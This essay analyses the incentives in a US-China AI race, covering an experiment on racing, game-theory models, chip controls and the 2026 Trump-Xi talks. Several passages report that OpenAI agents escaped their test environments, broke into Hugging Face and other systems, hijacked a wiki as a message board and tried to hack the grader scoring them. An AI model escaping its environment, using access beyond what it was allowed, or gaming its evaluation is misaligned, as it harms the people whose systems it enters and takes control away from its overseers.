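*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Fernández Domingos and Han (July 2026), reports an experiment in which pairs of participants played companies competing for technological supremacy. In each round, both chose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development earned more and moved a company further forward, and the company in the lead when the race ended won a 100-point prize.

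Each round was a deadlock, so the experiment did not compare a prisoner's dilemma with a stag hunt. The drawback of unsafe development was a personal risk to the winner, which the loser did not face. A winner who always chose unsafe development had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all their earnings from the race, depending on the group. Choosing it half the time halved that risk. In a tie, both players could suffer a loss.

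Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and used 2,888 decisions by 338 people in their main regressions. They had registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and the data supported neither. The first was that people would choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. The second was that a person's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict unsafe choices.

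The first failure is more surprising when we consider the whole race. The table gives the expected payoffs of players who commit to always safe or always unsafe development.

| Maximum risk | Game over the whole race | Trust threshold | Unsafe choices from round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Deadlock | None | 64% |
| 60% | Stag hunt | 0.68 | 56% |
| 90% | Stag hunt | 0.03 | 56% |

When the maximum risk is 90%, a player choosing between these two strategies should play safe unless almost certain that the rival won't play safe. Yet participants chose unsafe development as often as they did when the maximum risk was 60%.

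Players could mix safe and unsafe choices, which complicates the theory. One unsafe choice followed by safe ones is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe, and it carries little risk. Always playing safe is therefore not an equilibrium in any of the three groups once players can also copy their rival's last move. But in this richer model the equilibrium still shifts towards safety at 90%, so the model doesn't explain why behaviour stayed the same. The best-fitting version of the model assumes that people respond only weakly to differences in payoffs.

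The higher rate of unsafe choices in the 10% maximum-risk group is suggestive, but Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing how people behaved in the other two. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. In the regressions, maximum risk had no significant direct effect.

Fernández Domingos and Han then explored what did predict unsafe choices, and the clearest predictor was the rival's previous choice. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. The payoffs in a single round do not explain this, because unsafe development earns 1.4 more whatever the rival does. Players may have wanted to retaliate or to avoid falling further behind.

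The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In a regression that included both players' last moves and their positions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. When both players had just played safe, being behind was associated with more unsafe choices, but this result was barely statistically significant in one of the two full regressions and not significant in the other. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, being behind was associated with fewer unsafe choices.

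These patterns also do not prove that one player's unsafe choice causes the other's, since both choices depend on everything that happened earlier in the race. Fernández Domingos and Han found the patterns after their original predictions had failed, so confirming them will take a new experiment.

### How much this says about governments

The level of cooperation in these experiments is a poor guide to how often states would hold back. Much of it seems to come from individuals' sense of fairness towards strangers, which a government deciding on a military technology may give little weight. The sums were also small. The prize in the AI race was £2, and Gächter and colleagues paid most of their participants between about $3 and $5. They cite two other studies as evidence that larger payments would not change the results, and the game show *Golden Balls* suggests that some cooperation survives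 even when thousands of pounds are at stake. But losing that much money is still far less serious than a military defeat.

Governments also prepare far more for their decisions than people in experiments do. As van den Assem and colleagues point out, people in laboratories face unfamiliar tasks and cannot ask friends or experts for advice. Advisers might help a government see that restraint is in its interest, or they might notice a chance to exploit a rival where a student would not.

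The way greed and fear depend on expectations is more likely to apply to states. It requires only that a government have some reason to cooperate, generous or not, and weigh that reason against what it expects to give up by cooperating. Reducing what a government would lose by holding back should matter more if it thinks its rival is already racing, while reducing the prize for racing alone should matter more if it trusts its rival.

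The AI race experiment is weaker evidence about how governments would respond to a catastrophe, because only the winner faced the danger. A player could escape it by losing, but a state that lost a real race could still suffer if the winner lost control of its AI. Participants also saw their exact risk on screen in every round, and still behaved much the same whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Governments would have to rely on estimates that their own experts dispute.

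## Which payoff is growing between the United States and China

Observers can't see the United States' and China's payoffs directly, so they have to infer them from what AI systems can do, how far apart the two countries are in AI development, and what officials and developers say. Greed is growing if leading alone is becoming more valuable compared with joint restraint. Fear is growing if holding back while the other country races is becoming worse compared with racing too. Many developments affect both greed and fear, and some affect the two countries differently.

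### What a lone lead would be worth

*The Manhattan Trap* quotes Aschenbrenner's prediction that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". That would make T, the payoff for racing while the other state holds back, very high. It would also make an agreement hard to enforce, because a state that broke it and won would have little to fear from its rival's response. Aschenbrenner's warning about being left behind for good is a separate argument about S, the payoff for holding back alone. Either a high T or a low S could make an agreement unstable.

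Katzke and Futerman argue that the first developer would gain such an advantage only if progress were very rapid, AI undermined rivals' nuclear deterrents, and rivals failed to stop the project before it was finished. If progress were gradual, other states could maintain rough parity. If AI systems were less powerful, the advantage might go to the country that spreads AI through its economy, which may not be the one that develops it first.

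Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 that winning an AI race would be decisive. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, written with Matthew Rendall, they describe the disagreement over whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Some analysts worry that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a leak-proof missile defence possible. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat these methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Others expect espionage to erase any lead. Even brilliant designs would still have to get through procurement and production.

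Nobody can test these forecasts yet, but there is evidence about narrower advantages, such as hacking. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also took over a German software wiki to use as a message board. In Australia, they gained access to a New South Wales parks app and a non-public Medicare statistics portal.

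If only one state had such agents and could direct them, it might attack many of its rival's networks at once, which would raise T. But these incidents do not show how well the agents would do against military networks, and defenders could use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first. A rival that is only months behind will soon have similar tools, so the value of the lead depends on what the leading state can do before then. A few months could be enough to gain hidden, lasting access to the rival's systems.

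Codebreaking would raise the same question. Suppose one country's AI found a serious weakness in its rival's encryption. That country might read its rival's secrets until the rival switched to safer methods, and it could still read messages it had intercepted before the switch. The lead might not last, because the rival's laboratories could find the same weakness. But either country could make such a discovery first, so the possibility raises T and lowers S for both, as an advantage for attack does in Jervis's account.

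Neither example shows that a lead would bring dominance. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capability a country leads in, by how much, and whether the advantage would survive countermeasures and the next model release. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematical problem while China runs AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A better model also doesn't by itself supply the minerals, components, energy and trained people that drones need.

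A lone lead might provoke a war. According to Katzke and Futerman, a state that expected a rival's superintelligence to cancel its nuclear deterrent could attack data centres or chip factories first, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons. The leader could avoid this risk only if its rival did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or still thought it could win. But a project this large would be hard to hide, and a rival that still thought it could win might be right. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed that American companies were close to AGI. If these warnings are right, T grows by less than the prize does, because a bigger prize also gives the rival more reason to attack.

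### How quickly a state could catch up

A state risks less by holding back alone if it can catch up later. Parrack estimates that the United States leads China by only a few months in research and development but has about nine times as much computing power for AI. More computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments and more AI systems that do research at once.

Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, and could therefore do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. This implies that research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. The American laboratory could match the Chinese one's speed with about 29% of its own computing power. If it had twice as much computing power as the Chinese laboratory, it would be about 1.4 times as fast.

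The United States could also run far more AI in its economy and armed forces. If China spent half its computing power on research and the United States matched it, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for other uses as China. On these figures, the United States could slow down considerably and keep its advantage even while China raced. Its fear would be much lower under partial restraint than under a complete halt.

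The argument is weaker if China can pool its computing power and American companies cannot, or if export controls fail. Chinese laboratories have also stayed close to the frontier with far fewer chips. The Decoder reports an analysis, cited by Anthropic, in which the Chinese company Huawei has 4% of the American chip designer Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have kept up partly through smuggled chips and access to American computing power in foreign data centres. If that is the main reason, stricter enforcement of export controls could widen the gap. If the laboratories get more out of each chip, the nine-to-one advantage is worth less than it appears.

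Theft could suddenly erase the American research lead. Parrack warns that China could steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), copy research secrets, or train its own models on the outputs of American ones. That possibility makes a lone American lead less valuable and gives China an easier way to recover after falling behind. But it also removes the margin that would let the United States slow down safely, since a racing China could start from a copy of the best American model. Better security would restore that margin, but it would also make a lone lead last longer and therefore more tempting.

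Amodei argues, in a passage that Bauschard discusses, that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects could overtake them. If the lead were four months and China's progress were steady, a complete halt would use up the lead in four months, and continuing at half of China's speed would use it up in eight. Amodei fears that if China took the lead, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim about domination "more asserted than demonstrated".

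### The danger to both sides

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gives two reasons to think the danger has grown. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the grader that evaluated their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

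Parrack reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents, and that Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Elon Musk have joined Amodei in calling for a slower pace. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have also delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so Parrack thinks careful development may be no slower than racing. If so, racing gives less advantage, which lowers both greed and fear.

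The evidence for a growing danger is stronger than the evidence for a growing prize, because AI agents have already escaped their developer's control, while nobody has shown that a lead would be decisive. But the harm Amodei expects in the near future is still small compared with the military dominance Aschenbrenner predicts, so a government that believed both forecasts could still have positive greed. The danger would have to keep growing to outweigh that prize, and Amodei expects it to do so without better safeguards.

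Amodei also thinks a slowdown would achieve more now than in 2023, when others proposed a pause. He saw little use for the extra time then, because models could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. Researchers can now study models that can, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, R (the payoff from joint restraint) is rising, which lowers greed.

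Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, as Anthropic has already committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Only this last step would restrain China, and Amodei expects some of the steps to be much harder than others.

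In the second part of the essay, Amodei rejects the idea that AI has a fixed probability of disaster. Whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. This is a good reason to regulate developers, but it can also encourage a race. A government that trusts its own developers may conclude that the main danger is a rival's AI, and so want to finish first. Tan calls this incentive the saviour premium. Amodei expects Chinese projects to run risks that American companies are carefully preventing. The incidents of 2026 make that contrast less convincing, because they involved American companies, including less severe cases at Anthropic.

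### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the case for racing, but conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and both governments know it, a race risks war, loss of control and extreme concentration of power at home. A state that cares most about its survival would therefore prefer mutual restraint, and would race only if it expected its rival to.

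This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that states put survival first. Such a state wants dominance mainly for safety, so the assumption already keeps greed low. Katzke and Futerman make this assumption because advocates of racing present their case as defensive. A government that also wanted dominance for its own sake might accept the same dangers, and for that government the game could be a prisoner's dilemma.

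Katzke and Futerman also expect that states could verify an agreement, because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That looks less certain in 2026, when frontier AI companies also sell their models to the public.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. This would be false in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but it could be true in a stag hunt or a repeated prisoner's dilemma, though only for a state that trusts its rival enough. Each state can choose only its own restraint, and if it does, it bears the risk that the other will race.

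*The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, University of Technology Sydney, 2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which neither side can slow down, because Washington fears that doing so would let China catch up and Beijing fears that it would fall further behind. Both fears are reasons not to hold back while the other side continues. They fit a stag hunt just as well, because they don't show that either government would race if it knew the other would hold back.

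Zhang and Du may still be right that neither government will slow down, since two states that distrust each other will race in either game. They recommend narrower cooperation that requires neither trust nor a slowdown, such as containing AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and supply chains. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) likewise think the two countries are not ready to slow down but still have plenty to discuss.

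### What the Trump–Xi talks changed

President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the Washington meeting, the White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue covers more than systems far more capable than people. China's State Council announced the same measures in nearly the same words but kept the term "AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

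Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents, according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi then agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent also said they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

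None of the reported measures limits how fast either country develops AI, so they do little to change the choice between restraint and racing. They could still prevent a disaster. If an escaped American AI agent broke into Chinese government systems, for example, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and a prompt warning could prevent retaliation. By making a race less dangerous, the measures also slightly weaken one reason not to race, but that matters little if both countries are going to race anyway.

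The United States tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. Michelle Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the meeting. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new curbs as a test of the improved relationship.

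If chip controls work, they lower American fear, because China would gain ground more slowly if it raced while the United States held back. Their effect on Chinese fear is less clear, because China would fall further behind if it held back alone (a lower S) but would also do worse in a race (a lower P). The controls are more likely to damage trust. If Beijing sees them as an attempt to keep China permanently behind, it will consider American restraint less likely, and may race for that reason even if its own payoffs have not changed.

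### Greed and fear in what leaders say

A statement is good evidence of greed or fear only if it shows what a government would do in response to a particular choice by its rival. Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes, suggests that he values winning highly, but it doesn't show whether he prefers winning to mutual restraint. If whoever wins takes everything, losing must also be very bad, so the slogan is compatible with both greed and fear.

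Bessent has spoken mainly about the fear of losing. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead America's biggest AI risk (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). These remarks suggest that he considers losing to China either more likely or worse than a catastrophe that hits both countries.

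Trump made a more informative statement in early November. *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. This expresses fear more than greed, because he objects to falling behind, not to giving up a chance to get ahead. But it is weak evidence that he would join in mutual restraint, since guardrails could mean much less than holding back on dangerous development.

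However, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules on AI at the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November. Global rules would bind China too, so the fear that the United States would hold back alone explains his opposition only if he expects China to cheat. He may instead want to protect the American lead, which would be greed. Or he may prefer that both countries develop AI quickly, which would make the game closer to a deadlock.

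At the same meeting, Xi called for the two countries to address AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control. China had already called the new dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, as reported in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). These statements suggest that Chinese leaders see some shared danger. But a country that is behind also has more to gain from rules that slow the leader, so its support for such rules does not show what it would do if it were ahead.

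Chinese officials see greed in American proposals for restraint. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei accepts that the United States will eventually need to cooperate with China, yet calls for restrictions on chips, computing power and models to slow China down. These reactions are better evidence of how China views American intentions than of China's own payoffs. If Beijing believes that the United States wants dominance, it will expect an American offer of restraint to be temporary or one-sided.

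The closest Chinese counterpart to Trump's condition comes from Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek. Liu wrote that slowing his own work would achieve nothing, because other companies' models would still advance and end his career just the same. He concluded, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too" (Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He also distrusts Anthropic and OpenAI to share the best AI widely. Both concerns are about what happens if others keep racing, but they are one employee's views and weak evidence of government policy.

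Greed can look like fear when a government treats equality as a defeat. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic contrasted a 2028 in which the United States has a commanding lead with one in which China keeps pace, leading to "authoritarian AI leadership". ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises the company for holding such beliefs with more confidence than the facts support. A government that shared Anthropic's view would put little value on any mutual restraint that left the two countries level. R could then be below T, even if the government described its motive entirely as fear of China.

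A government may also deliberately present greed as defence. Defence is easier to justify at home, and in Baliga and Sjöström's model even states that intend to build a weapon gain by sounding peaceful. Capability tests cannot reveal the motive, because they measure what an AI system can do, not how much a government wants to have it first. Export controls are ambiguous too, since a state might impose them to avoid falling behind or to extend its lead.

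A government's response to a rival that is holding back would be more revealing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If American leaders believed this and expected it to last, racing anyway would be evidence of greed, or of a preference for fast development whatever China did. But they may think that China is hiding its efforts or will start racing later, in which case the same decision could come from fear.
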